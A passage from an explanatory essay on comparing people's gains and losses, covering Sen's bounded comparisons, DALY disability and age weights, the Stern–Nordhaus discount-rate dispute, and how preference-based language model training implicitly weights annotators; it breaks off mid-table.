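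Reporting where the verdict changes avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to choose a set first. An official can announce that A is the better garden if Ann's unit is worth more than 0.9 of Ben's, and leave others to judge whether it is. If everyone puts the figure above 0.9, the matter is settled, even if they disagree about everything else. If some put it at 0.8, everyone knows exactly what the dispute is about, but the calculation does not settle who is right.

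### When a wide set leaves options unranked

A set of models wide enough that nobody objects to it may be too wide to settle anything people argue about, leaving only conclusions that needed no theorem, such as that Nero acted wrongly. One model with an eccentric scale can also block a ranking that all the others support, just as any one person could under Adler's rule for ranking lives.

Pivato is more optimistic. He argues that rough comparisons are enough for many policy questions, such as whether to move wealth from the very rich to the very poor, spend public money on disaster relief, or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. The Pareto comparison can't settle any of these, because in each case somebody loses. People argue about some of them, including taxes on the very rich. Still, the method works best when gains are many times larger than losses. It will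 usually help little in a dispute where gains and losses are close and both sides have plausible scales.

Incomplete rankings may also be hard to explain. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025), which concerns choices that affect how many people exist, objects that accepting incompleteness often leaves it unclear how and why two options can be compared. Sen's test is less vulnerable to this objection than a bare list of rankings because it provides a reason. A and B are unranked because Ben's loss is 90 per cent of Ann's gain and the bound is only 0.5.

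An official who has to act can choose any option that no other option beats. Under a bound of 0.5, that rules out C and D, and she could toss a coin to choose between A and B. But Ann and Ben may each have reasons for their preferred plan, and deciding by coin toss ignores those reasons.

Institutions often keep things as they are when they can't agree on a change. This gives people who like the present arrangement a reason to demand a wide set of reasonable scales. If nobody makes the transfer from the man with £2,000 because it is unranked, the visitor gets the outcome he wanted without persuading anyone. A government could instead make the transfer unless every reasonable scale opposed it, which would favour the other side. The dispute would then be about the default, and people would probably take the same sides as before.

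The rule can also permit a series of switches that ends in a worse plan. Suppose the garden now follows plan A and the bound is 0.5. A and B are unranked, so an official may switch to B. B and C are also unranked, so her successor may switch to C, even though every admissible scale ranks C below A. The successor can avoid this by refusing any plan that ranks below one the garden had before, but she then has to keep a record of past choices.

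### Putting probabilities on the models

Roberts proposes a way to get a complete ranking when comparing people's gains and losses is meaningful but the information is incomplete. An official can assign probabilities to the possible utility functions and choose the option with the largest expected total. Roberts describes Sen's method as the extremely cautious alternative, since it ranks two options only when one is certain to have the larger total. Under Roberts's proposal, an extreme model can't block a ranking by itself, because an unlikely model has little influence unless the stakes under it are enormous.

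He acknowledges that the method involves "a degree of conjecture". The method also needs a common unit across the models. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that Ann's unit is worth half of Ben's or twice as much as his. If she keeps Ben's unit at 1, Ann's has an expected value of 1.25, and A beats B by 1.35 to 1. If she keeps Ann's unit at 1, Ben's has an expected value of 1.25, and B beats A by 1.25 to 1.125. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations. To choose between them, she has to decide whether she is uncertain about Ann's feelings or Ben's, and she can't determine that from their scores.

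Roberts sees merit in an intermediate rule, which ranks one option above another when it is very likely to have the larger total. This avoids the problem of units, because which of A and B has the larger total in each model depends only on the ratio. But if the probability threshold is too low, the rule can again produce a circle. Suppose each of the three officials' opinions has a probability of one third. Then x beats y with a probability of two thirds, y beats z with the same probability, and so does z against x. A threshold of 60 per cent produces a circle, while any threshold above two thirds leaves all three pairs unranked.

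Causal models are easier to average because they often predict the same measurable quantity. In the college example, one model predicts that the group would have scored 5 points more and the other predicts 20. If the two are equally likely, the expected difference is 12.5 points, and there is only one way to calculate it. Researchers can also revise the probabilities by studying how pupils' scores change when their schools improve. An official who is uncertain how strongly Ann and Ben feel can look for evidence too, although it will be weaker. But if she is uncertain how much their feelings ought to count, a probability of one half is only a measure of her confidence in an ethical view, and Ben has no reason to accept it as an estimate of anything.

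## What happened when past value disputes became disputes about parameters

The fifth premise of the relocation argument is that people gain nothing by arguing about a model's parameters instead of the original decision. Global health and climate economics both provide tests of this premise. In each field, specialists turned a moral question (whose illness matters most, or how much people today owe future generations) into a few numbers, which others then debated publicly for decades. The premise is false of a dispute if the change was an improvement overall, judged by how many items were disputed, how much they affected verdicts, how visible the value judgements were and how responsive they were to evidence.

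### One scale for death and illness

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures death and illness in the same unit, a lost year of healthy life. The World Bank introduced it in 1993, and the Global Burden of Disease study uses it to estimate the harm done by diseases and injuries in almost every country. A death counts as the years the person could otherwise have expected to live. An illness counts as the years spent ill multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. With a weight of 0.05, twenty years of illness count as much as one year lost to early death.

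Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, openly described the measure as depending on four "social choices": how many years of life are lost when someone dies at a given age, how much a year is worth at different ages, whether future years count for less, and how to weight disabilities. Murray gave a year of life at age x a weight of 0.1658 · x · e^(−0.04x), arguing that children and old people depend on adults. The weight peaks at age 25, where a year counts as 1.52, and falls to 0.71 by age 70. A disease that takes 1,000 healthy years from people aged 25 therefore outranks one that takes 2,000 from people aged 70, by about 1,520 to 1,410.

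Murray also discounted future years at 3 per cent a year, so a loss of L years counts as (1 − e^(−0.03L))/0.03 years. The table applies this, without age weights, to three invented diseases. It shows blindness twice because the study later lowered its weight from 0.60 to 0.20.

| Disease | DALYs, no discounting | DALYs, 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| kills 100 newborns, who lose 80 years each | 8,000 | 3,031 |
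| kills 200 people aged 60, who lose 25 years each | 5,000 | 3,518 |
| blinds 1,000 people for ten years, weight 0.60 | 6,000 | 5,184 |
| blinds 1,000 people for ten years, weight 0.20 | 2,000 | 1,728 |

If the weight for blindness is 0.60, the disease that kills newborns ranks first without discounting and last with it. If the weight is 0.20, blindness ranks last either way, and discounting affects only which of the two fatal diseases ranks first.

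Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, called the implications of age weighting and discounting unacceptable. They also argued that measuring the burden of disease and allocating money to reduce it need different information, and that a health service would act inequitably if it simply tried to minimise total DALYs. For example, a treatment that gives a sighted person ten more years averts ten DALYs. If blindness has a weight of 0.60, the same treatment averts only four for a person who remains blind, because six are lost to the disability. A weight that seems harmless as a description of health can therefore give blind people lower priority than sighted people for heart surgery.

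### Why the weights changed

A small group of health professionals set the disability weights that the study published in 1996, relying partly on the person trade-off. This method asks, for example, how many people one would have to cure of an illness to do as much good as saving a given number of lives. Critics objected to both the method and the choice of respondents. Professionals know many diseases, but the public has a claim to be heard on public priorities. Patients know their own condition best, but *Review of disability weight studies* reports that they tend to rate it as less bad than others do. They may have adapted to it, or outsiders may overestimate how bad it is.

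For the 2010 study, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) turned to the public, surveying 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. For each question, respondents compared two people, briefly described in everyday language, and said which was healthier. The answers were very similar across cultures, although critics had expected them to vary greatly. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

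This is evidence against one objection to a common scale, but it covers less than it seems to. A correlation measures whether two groups space the conditions similarly, and it would stay the same if one group thought every illness half as bad compared with death. Only the online survey asked people to compare preventing illness with saving lives, and 93 per cent of its respondents had been through higher education. The comparison between blindness and infant deaths therefore depends on the answers of an unusually educated group. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would make the same trade-off.

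Besides the fall for blindness, the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01, while the weight for untreated epilepsy rose from 0.15 to 0.42. The weights changed partly because opinions had changed and partly because the question had. The earlier study had not clearly separated health from well-being, and the new one asked only about health. A respondent may consider a blind man healthy and still think losing one's sight is a terrible misfortune. Salomon and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain the lower weight for blindness. They also suspect that naming illegal drugs in some descriptions led respondents to mark those conditions down out of disapproval. Better wording could correct the second problem, but whether a health ministry should care about health or well-being is a value judgement, and the respondents weren't asked to make it.

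### Why age weights and discounting disappeared

The 2010 study also dropped age weights and discounting. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* attributes this to a wish to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Critics had attacked both choices for more than a decade, and by 2010 the study explicitly aimed to describe lost health. A weight based on how much other people depend on a 25-year-old has no obvious place in a description of the 25-year-old's health. The dispute seems to have made the two parameters hard to defend, and the study's organisers could remove them for simplicity without having to say which side was right.

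No survey result forced the change, and it is hard to see how one could have. Researchers can find out whether people think a year at 25 is worth more than a year at 70, but not whether those people are right. Removing the age weights didn't remove the value judgement, because counting every year equally is also a position on how much age matters. Counting a year in 2090 the same as a year now is a value judgement too. Fewer people object to counting years equally, and it needs less explaining.

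The DALY did fairly well at reducing the number of disputed items. One set of 220 weights served for 289 diseases and injuries, which people would otherwise have had to compare one pair at a time, and the revision then removed two disputed parameters. But successive revisions also made studies harder to interpret and compare, according to Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015) in *The evolution of the DALY*. The weights also changed in response to evidence, which a minister's hunch about blindness would not have done. The invented diseases show how much a verdict can still depend on a single number.

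Visibility is harder to judge. Anand and Hanson could attack the age weights because Murray had printed the formula. *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years* notes that the original study also gave its results with and without age weights and discounting. A careful reader could therefore see what difference they made. The simpler measure comes with no such comparison, so readers lack that prompt to ask what difference such choices make.

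### The discount rate for climate damage

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for large and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, favoured a slower start. They disagreed about some of the science and the likely damage, but much of the difference came from the discount rate, which determines how much it is worth paying now to prevent a loss later. Both used a formula named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

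r = δ + ηg

The discount rate r has two parts. The first, δ, is the rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. The second, ηg, allows for future people being richer. Here g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person's consumption rises. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, as with the logarithm in the example of Robbins's £100 transfer. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

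Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the small chance that humanity will not survive. He thought that being born later was no reason for a person to count for less. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, his discount rate was 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched the returns people get on investments, since a government that accepts a lower return on climate policy could leave its descendants better off by investing elsewhere. His figures of 1.5 per cent for δ, 2 for η and about 2 per cent for growth give 5.5 per cent. The table shows what each rate implies for $1 million of damage in a hundred years, and the effect of swapping only the two values of δ.

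| | δ | η | g | r | Worth paying now to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The two economists' figures differ by a factor of more than fifty. δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their rates, and the rest comes from η and g. Many people still took the dispute to be about δ, because that is where the question of whether future people matter equally arises. A person who agrees with Stern on δ but accepts Nordhaus's other figures would still pay only $18,000.

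The formula also exposed a tension in Stern's position. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that an η of 1 shows little concern for inequality, and that combining it with a δ of 0.1 per cent has absurd consequences. In a simple economy where investments earn 4 per cent, the best share of income to save is (0.04 − δ)/(0.04η), or 97.5 per cent. Raising η to 2 halves it. Nordhaus's figures have awkward implications too. They make a dollar worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, which is a reason to discount damage to rich descendants but also a reason for rich countries to give far more to poor ones today. Each point gives supporters of those figures something to answer, even though neither is an observation of the world. Such points would be harder to press against someone who says only that we owe the future a lot, or not very much.

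Nordhaus's appeal to investment returns doesn't determine all the parameters. If growth is 2 per cent, a δ of 0.1 per cent with an η of 2.7 gives the same 5.5 per cent as his own figures. Nordhaus pointed out that a near-zero δ leads to much the same climate policy if η rises enough to keep the match with market returns. The evidence therefore leaves δ and η underdetermined, as the relocation argument's second premise claims, but the choice between pairs that match market returns makes little difference to what a government should do.

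### What the experts agreed on

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje tested how far the disagreement extends. They surveyed more than 200 experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and asked about the overall discount rate and each of its components.

| | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1 | 0 to 5 |
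| growth | 1.6% | −2 to 5% |
| recommended discount rate | 2% | 0 to 10% |

The experts disagreed widely on every component, and most did not recommend the rate their own answers imply under the Ramsey formula. Many wanted to allow for things the formula leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth. Even so, more than three quarters found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. That range includes Stern's rate but not Nordhaus's, which is well outside it.

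Researchers could find this agreement because the dispute had become one about a few numbers. An expert who thinks that δ must be zero and one who follows market interest rates can both accept 2 per cent without settling their ethical disagreement. The agreement is still loose, because preventing the $1 million of damage is worth $370,000 at 1 per cent and $52,000 at 3 per cent. The experts also have similar training and may share the same mistakes. Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom later put the questions to philosophers. The title of their 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, gives the main finding. The philosophers' agreement makes it less likely that the economists' answers merely reflect the habits of their profession, though neither group is a sample of the public.

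Some of the three components depend on evidence more than others. Economists can improve growth forecasts and observe interest rates, but no data will show that people born in 2100 count for less. Official practice has only partly followed the evidence. In 2023 the White House budget office lowered the main rate in its guidance on regulations to 2 per cent, partly because real interest rates had fallen since the 2003 guidance, which used 3 and 7 per cent. In January 2025 an executive order on deregulation restored the 2003 guidance. The $1 million of damage is worth $138,000 at 2 per cent and about $1,150 at 7 per cent. People who wanted fewer regulations could get some of what they wanted by changing a number in a technical document, much as the relocation argument would predict.

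Climate economics nevertheless did better than the fifth premise implies. The same three parameters apply to every long-term policy, and the survey narrowed the range in serious dispute from a factor of more than fifty to about seven. Anyone who can read the formula can also see the value judgements in it.

### Who gets to argue about the numbers

On a less favourable account of both cases, putting the question in technical form left a few hundred specialists to decide something in which everybody has a stake. Most people can't read the formula or don't know that it exists. A voter may have strong views about what we owe our grandchildren and never hear that her government settled the matter by choosing between discount rates of 2 and 7 per cent.

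Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) make this charge against the DALY in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*. They argue that a policymaker given a single estimate receives "a contested normative judgment presented as an epidemiological fact". They cite a household survey in Cape Town whose disability weights differed significantly from the global set, and a study of Indian hospitals in which the choice of weights changed how cost-effective treatments appeared. They also object to who pays for the figures. The Gates Foundation gave $105 million to found the institute in Seattle that runs the burden study, and another $279 million in 2017. The foundation also uses DALYs to help decide its own grants.

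Part of their complaint concerns missing data. Estimates of child mortality from the institute and the World Health Organization have differed by 15 to 20 per cent in several regions, and better registers of births and deaths would narrow that gap regardless of anyone's views on disability. But the charge about visibility is serious. Abdi and colleagues themselves call for a public revision of the age weights and discount rates in DALYs, although the main study dropped both in 2010. If researchers who write about these measures can lose track of the value judgements in them, a busy health minister is unlikely to keep track.

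Their remedy counts against the strongest version of the charge. They want disability advocates and people in poorer countries to help revise the weights, which is possible only because there are weights to revise. The surveys for the 2010 study also show that technical form need not exclude ordinary people. Of the 2,610 people who answered in Bangladesh, 1,125 had never been to school, and they had as much right as any professor to say which of two people was healthier. The specialists decided for themselves whether health was the right thing to measure and whether a child's lost years should count for more than an old man's, but they could have put those questions to the public too.

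## Scale and comparison choices in AI training objectives

Murray published the formula for his age weights, so critics could see what to dispute. Companies that train language models on people's preferences also determine how much each person's preference counts, but the weights follow from details of the method and rarely appear as numbers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats this training as a way of combining votes. They explain that standard methods treat annotators, the people who judge a model's responses, as interchangeable, so disagreement between them counts as error around a shared opinion. That does little harm when annotators are checking whether a sum is right, but they want different things when the question is how frankly a chatbot should talk about assisted dying, and the training has to favour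 some of them.

### How training from preferences works

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has five steps:

1. A language model writes two or more candidate responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators compare the responses in pairs and label the better one.
3. The developer pools everyone's labels.
4. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts the labels.
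5. Further training changes the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for departing from the starting model.

Step 4 needs an assumption about why labels for the same pair differ. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. If responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the chance that an annotator prefers y is

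P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3 per cent. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula.

Whose preferences count depends first on whom the developer hires. If a company hires mostly graduates, graduates have most of the influence. Pooling the labels then weights annotators by how many they supply, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 100. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect on people as one that answers each question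 by copying a randomly chosen annotator.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority verdict. A response that wins by 51 to 49 then counts the same as one that wins by 99 to 1. As a result, the reward model ranks responses by how many pairwise comparisons they win.

### How errors become a scale

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response 1 by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer response 2 by 5 units. If a unit means the same for everybody, response 2 is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. If everyone labels without error, response 1 receives 60 per cent of the labels. If errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, members of the first group pick response 1 only 73 per cent of the time, and members of the second do so only 0.7 per cent of the time. Response 1 then receives 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.441, or about 44 per cent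 of the labels. Which response gets the majority therefore depends on how annotators make errors, even when their preferences stay the same.

The result changes because hesitant annotators partly cancel out their own side's votes. A member of the majority picks her favourite 23 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, and a member of the minority picks his 49 points more often. Each minority member therefore counts 2.1 times as much as each majority member. Response 2 wins whenever this ratio is above 1.5, because the majority has 1.5 times as many people.

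The noise assumption therefore sets the scale for comparing annotators, and it gives consistent annotators more weight. It defines a unit as the gap at which someone picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, and it treats that gap as equally large for everybody. List's imaginary instrument required a similar assumption, that equal readings mean equal gains. But people can be consistent without feeling strongly. A rested annotator makes fewer slips than a tired one, and someone who always picks the shorter response will rarely contradict himself, even if he cares little about the choice.

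Researchers can measure how consistent people are by repeating questions. In one dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and they changed their answers on 6.9 per cent of the repeated questions. Repeats can show who is consistent, but not whether those people have more at stake.

This scale also rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators whose errors follow the formula can gain influence by labelling as if their preferences were stronger than they are. If everyone in the 60 per cent majority always picked response 1, response 1's share of the labels would rise from 44 to 60 per cent.

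Consistent annotators still count for less than a utilitarian would want. Members of the second group feel five times as strongly as members of the first but count only 2.1 times as much, because nobody can pick a response more than 100 per cent of the time. The reward model gives response 2 a lead of only 0.24, when the true average lead is 1.4. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves a related result for reward models that score responses by their features, provided the differences between responses follow a bell curve. Such a model weights each person's preferences by how uncertain their choices are, so a unit of a confident person's preference counts for less. A confident annotator still has more influence overall than a hesitant one with the same tastes, but the extra influence levels off as confidence grows.

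The weight on the penalty in step 5, λ, determines how strongly training favors the highest-scoring response. The optimal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows how often this model gives response 2, which scores 0.24 higher than response 1.

| Starting model gives response 2 | Trained with λ = 1 | Trained with λ = 0.1 |
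|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 56% | 91% |
| 10% of the time | 12% | 54% |

With an even start and λ at 1, the trained model reproduces the split in the labels. When λ falls to 0.1, people who prefer response 1 get it only 9 per cent of the time, although they are the majority. The second row shows that the starting model's tendencies also matter, even though they come from earlier training and not from these annotators. An engineer may set λ just to stop the model from drifting into strange text, without thinking of it as a decision about how often the losing side gets the response it prefers.

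### Training as a Borda count

Reward models usually rank more than two responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen candidate. The theorem applies to a single prompt and requires enough labels to know the true win rate for every pair of candidates. The reward model must also be free to give each response any score, and the best-fitting scores must be finite. The annotators' errors don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

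If a response's reward is too low, the formula predicts fewer wins than the response actually gets, and raising the reward improves the fit. At the best fit, the response's average predicted win rate against the candidates therefore equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

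The candidate pool matters because each win rate is an average over the pool. Suppose a user asks about assisted dying, and the candidates are a frank answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Annotators prefer the frank answer to the cautious one 60 per cent of the time and to the refusal 70 per cent. They prefer the cautious answer to the refusal 85 per cent of the time. The table gives each answer's average win rate against the other two.

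| | One refusal in the pool | Two refusals in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | **65.0%** | 66.7% |
| Cautious answer | 62.5% | **70.0%** |

The frank answer scores higher than the cautious one until a second refusal, worded slightly differently, is added to the candidates. The cautious answer then scores higher, much as listing a garden plan twice changed the winner for Ann and Ben. Since a language model usually writes the candidates, its tendency to refuse can determine which of two other answers the training favours.

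The Borda rule also tends to favour compromises, as it did for the Zurich students who chose on behalf of others. It can rank a bland answer that few people dislike above a distinctive one with many supporters and many opponents. Whether that is a fault depends on what the answer is for, since a public health service might want the bland one but a novelist looking for ideas probably wouldn't.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, so two similar refusals together count roughly as much as one. The correction needs a measure of the distance between responses, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's task becomes specifying which responses count as close. An engineer may see a refusal with a helpline number and one without as duplicates, but the difference could matter a great deal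 to someone in distress.

Real reward models don't meet all the theorem's conditions, because they must also score responses that nobody has labelled, which they do using features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can produce a model that ranks one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so a unanimous preference can be overridden when it depends on a feature that has little effect on the overall fit. No annotator has a reason to defend this failure, unlike the choices of scale and candidates, so engineers can treat it as a defect and try to remove it.

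### Asking what a better response is worth

Preference labels show which response is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only such labels can always find the best model, however many labels it has. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style on two others. The second model is preferred on two of the three prompts. A developer who cares most about the medical error should choose the first model, and a developer who cares equally about all three prompts should choose the second. Both developers would give the same labels, so any method that uses only these labels must choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them.

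The theorem concerns one developer's priorities across prompts, so it would apply even if all the annotators agreed. Disagreement between people adds a further comparison.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five paid annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one, though no one had to pay the stated amount. The annotators made more than 25,000 judgements about responses from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. For some of these, they valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Annotators reported that the extra question made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer.

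Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with a version that fits the stated amounts. In the most direct test, annotators chose between two artificial models that differed on three prompts. The version using amounts matched the annotator's choice in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for DPO. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true value of each response, its average reward was 50 per cent higher than DPO's.

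The real judgements gave more mixed results when used to train a small language model. Both methods ranked the preferred response first about 51 per cent of the time. When larger stated amounts counted for more, the new method led by 56.7 to 52.8 per cent. That comparison favours a method trained on amounts, but the new method also led by three points when another language model judged which differences were important. DPO did better on differences of style. The new method's lead varied widely with the strength of the penalty, so these figures are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

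Money is an imperfect common unit because a dollar means more to someone who has few of them. In the example with two groups, suppose everyone would pay a dollar for each unit of preference. Averaged over all annotators, the offers are $2.00 for response 2 and $0.60 for response 1. If members of the second group can pay only a fifth as much per unit, they offer a dollar each, and response 1 wins by $0.60 to $0.40. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, this reversal would occur if the second group had a fifth of the first group's income.

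Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, a form of variance normalization. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the values by a constant leaves the best model unchanged. But the theorem covers only a single constant applied to every value, and dividing five people's amounts by five different numbers changes how much each person counts. This may be reasonable if all five are estimating what one developer wants, since it removes differences in how they use money. It needs a separate defence if they are expressing their own preferences.

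If the second group pays a fifth as much for everything, the rescaling removes the effect of its lower income, but it would also remove a real difference if the group's members cared five times as much about everything. The rescaling leaves only how much this pair matters to a person compared with the other pairs that person judged, so the choice of pairs affects the result. A developer could collect income data and correct for income directly. That would make part of the problem factual, although the size of the correction would depend on how quickly a dollar loses value as people become richer.

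Asking each annotator for a second comparison can also help. When labels split evenly between two responses, everyone may be indifferent, or half the annotators may strongly favour each response. One label per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue an egalitarian objective as well as a utilitarian one. However, if the analysis relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, it still measures strength of preference by how consistently people choose.

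### What the alternatives assume

Aouad and colleagues keep the simple labels and change how the model is trained on them. Standard training penalises a wrong prediction more the more confident it was, while their sign estimator counts every wrong ranking equally. They assume that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the population's average. If two responses are equally good on average, then as many people favour one as the other, and each wins half the labels. A response that wins more than half must therefore be better on average.

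They tested the estimator on simulated people based on real users, without assuming symmetry. Its rankings disagreed with the population's average preferences 8 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for standard training. But symmetry is least plausible when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. In an example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard training, 70 per cent of users prefer one option slightly, by 1 unit, and the other 30 per cent strongly prefer the alternative. Even if the strong preference is 10 units or more, the first option gets 51 per cent of the labels. The sign estimator would choose it too, because with only one pair it also follows the majority of labels.

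Other researchers measure a method's worst case by its distortion. This is the largest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers, over all populations that could have produced the labels. Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues, who assume that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry errors with the same sharpness η, where a larger η means fewer errors. When η is large and there is no penalty, the distortion of standard training can reach at least about η and is at most of the order of η². No method that sees one label per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

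If η is 20, people pick the better response 73 per cent of the time when the gap is one twentieth of the scale. On these approximate bounds, no method could guarantee much more than a tenth of the best achievable average utility. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more accurate, because their errors are the only evidence of how strongly they feel. The bounds also depend on a scale that nobody has measured. Limiting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 sets the same maximum for what each person can have at stake, although some people can still have more at stake than others. If η is the same for everyone, people who choose between two responses with equal consistency have equally strong preferences between them.

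Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound of η/2. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half the labels, on average, against those of any rival model, rather than giving each response a score. If three responses beat each other in a circle by equal majorities, the ideal model gives each one a third of the time. If one response beats every other, the ideal model always gives that response. In the assisted dying example, it would give the frank answer however many identical refusals were in the pool, though Halpern and colleagues warn that inexact copies can still affect the method.

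Nash learning still follows the majority of labels. With no penalty, it would always give the two groups response 1 if they labelled without error, and response 2 if they made Bradley–Terry errors. The number of identical candidates no longer arbitrarily affects the result, but the result still depends on who the annotators are and how their errors relate to their feelings.

Wojtowicz and colleagues make it easier to see which people a model helps or harms. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of a response, and estimate the weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to that person's own choices. They measure a person's welfare as the average utility that person gets from the model's decisions, compared with choosing between the options at random. This again measures how strongly people prefer an option by how consistently they choose it. The assumption about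 features did fairly well in their tests. The kidney data were the only data where a more flexible formula predicted people's choices better on both measures of fit, and ignoring the extra flexibility there would reduce total welfare by about 1 per cent.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried several training objectives on data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Standard training, maximising total welfare and following a randomly chosen person's preferences each left some people worse off than random choices would have. They then maximised total welfare subject to a floor on each person's welfare, which has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise be below it. The floor prevented this harm, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose, mainly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate without reducing others'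 welfare.

If the floor is what each person would get from random choices, an analyst can check it without comparing people, by seeing whether anyone falls below their own floor. But the choice of floor can decide the outcome. If the two groups' dispute were the only question, favouring either response would put one group below the floor, so the model would have to give each response half the time. If the floor were instead what people get from the company's current model, whoever benefits from that model would keep the advantage.

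### Whether written principles avoid the problem

Developers also train models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In the original form of Constitutional AI, one such technique, a language model compares responses using the principles, and its judgements replace some of the human labels. A firm rule can avoid the difficulties with annotators' errors and incomes. If the rule is that a model must never help anyone make a nerve agent, nobody has to measure how much the person asking wants to know.

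Halpern and colleagues think the same problem arises with written principles, because people have to combine their views about which principles to include, and somebody has to use discretion when principles conflict. Suppose a document tells a model to be honest and kind, and a user asks whether her novel is any good. If honesty always comes first, nobody needs a common scale for the two, but the smallest gain in accuracy justifies any amount of distress. If the model should be tactful unless the matter is serious, someone has to judge how serious the novel's faults are. When a language model makes that judgement, how it weighs honesty against kindness may come from earlier training on preference labels. If its comparisons are then used to train a reward model, the candidate pool and the noise assumption still affect the result.

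Written principles make some value judgements easier to find. A reader who thinks honesty should yield to kindness can point to the sentence she objects to, which she couldn't do with 200,000 labels. She can also propose a different sentence, and researchers have experimented with writing a constitution from public input. But if a principle relies on a vague word such as "serious", readers may learn little from it about what the model does. A developer could check by asking the model to choose between a kinder response and a more accurate one, then varying the difference in accuracy until its preference switches. Readers would learn more if the developer published that switching point than they would from the word "serious".

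### What designers can do

A developer who accepts that some choice of scale is unavoidable could disclose that choice, including who the annotators were, how many labels each supplied, where the candidate responses came from, and how strong the penalty was. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that choices such as group weights and welfare floors concentrate power in whoever makes them, and that ordinary training already makes similar choices without announcing them. The case against relying on disclosure is that few users would understand a list of settings, just as most voters don't understand a discount rate, and that it would show annotators how to gain influence by exaggerating. It would be more useful to state the consequences, for example that a 40 per cent minority prevails if each of its members counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a member of the majority.

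Developers could also test several scales before choosing one. The table shows such a test for the two groups, using the weight of a second-group member relative to a first-group member.

| Scale | Weight of a second-group member | Winner |
|---|---|---|
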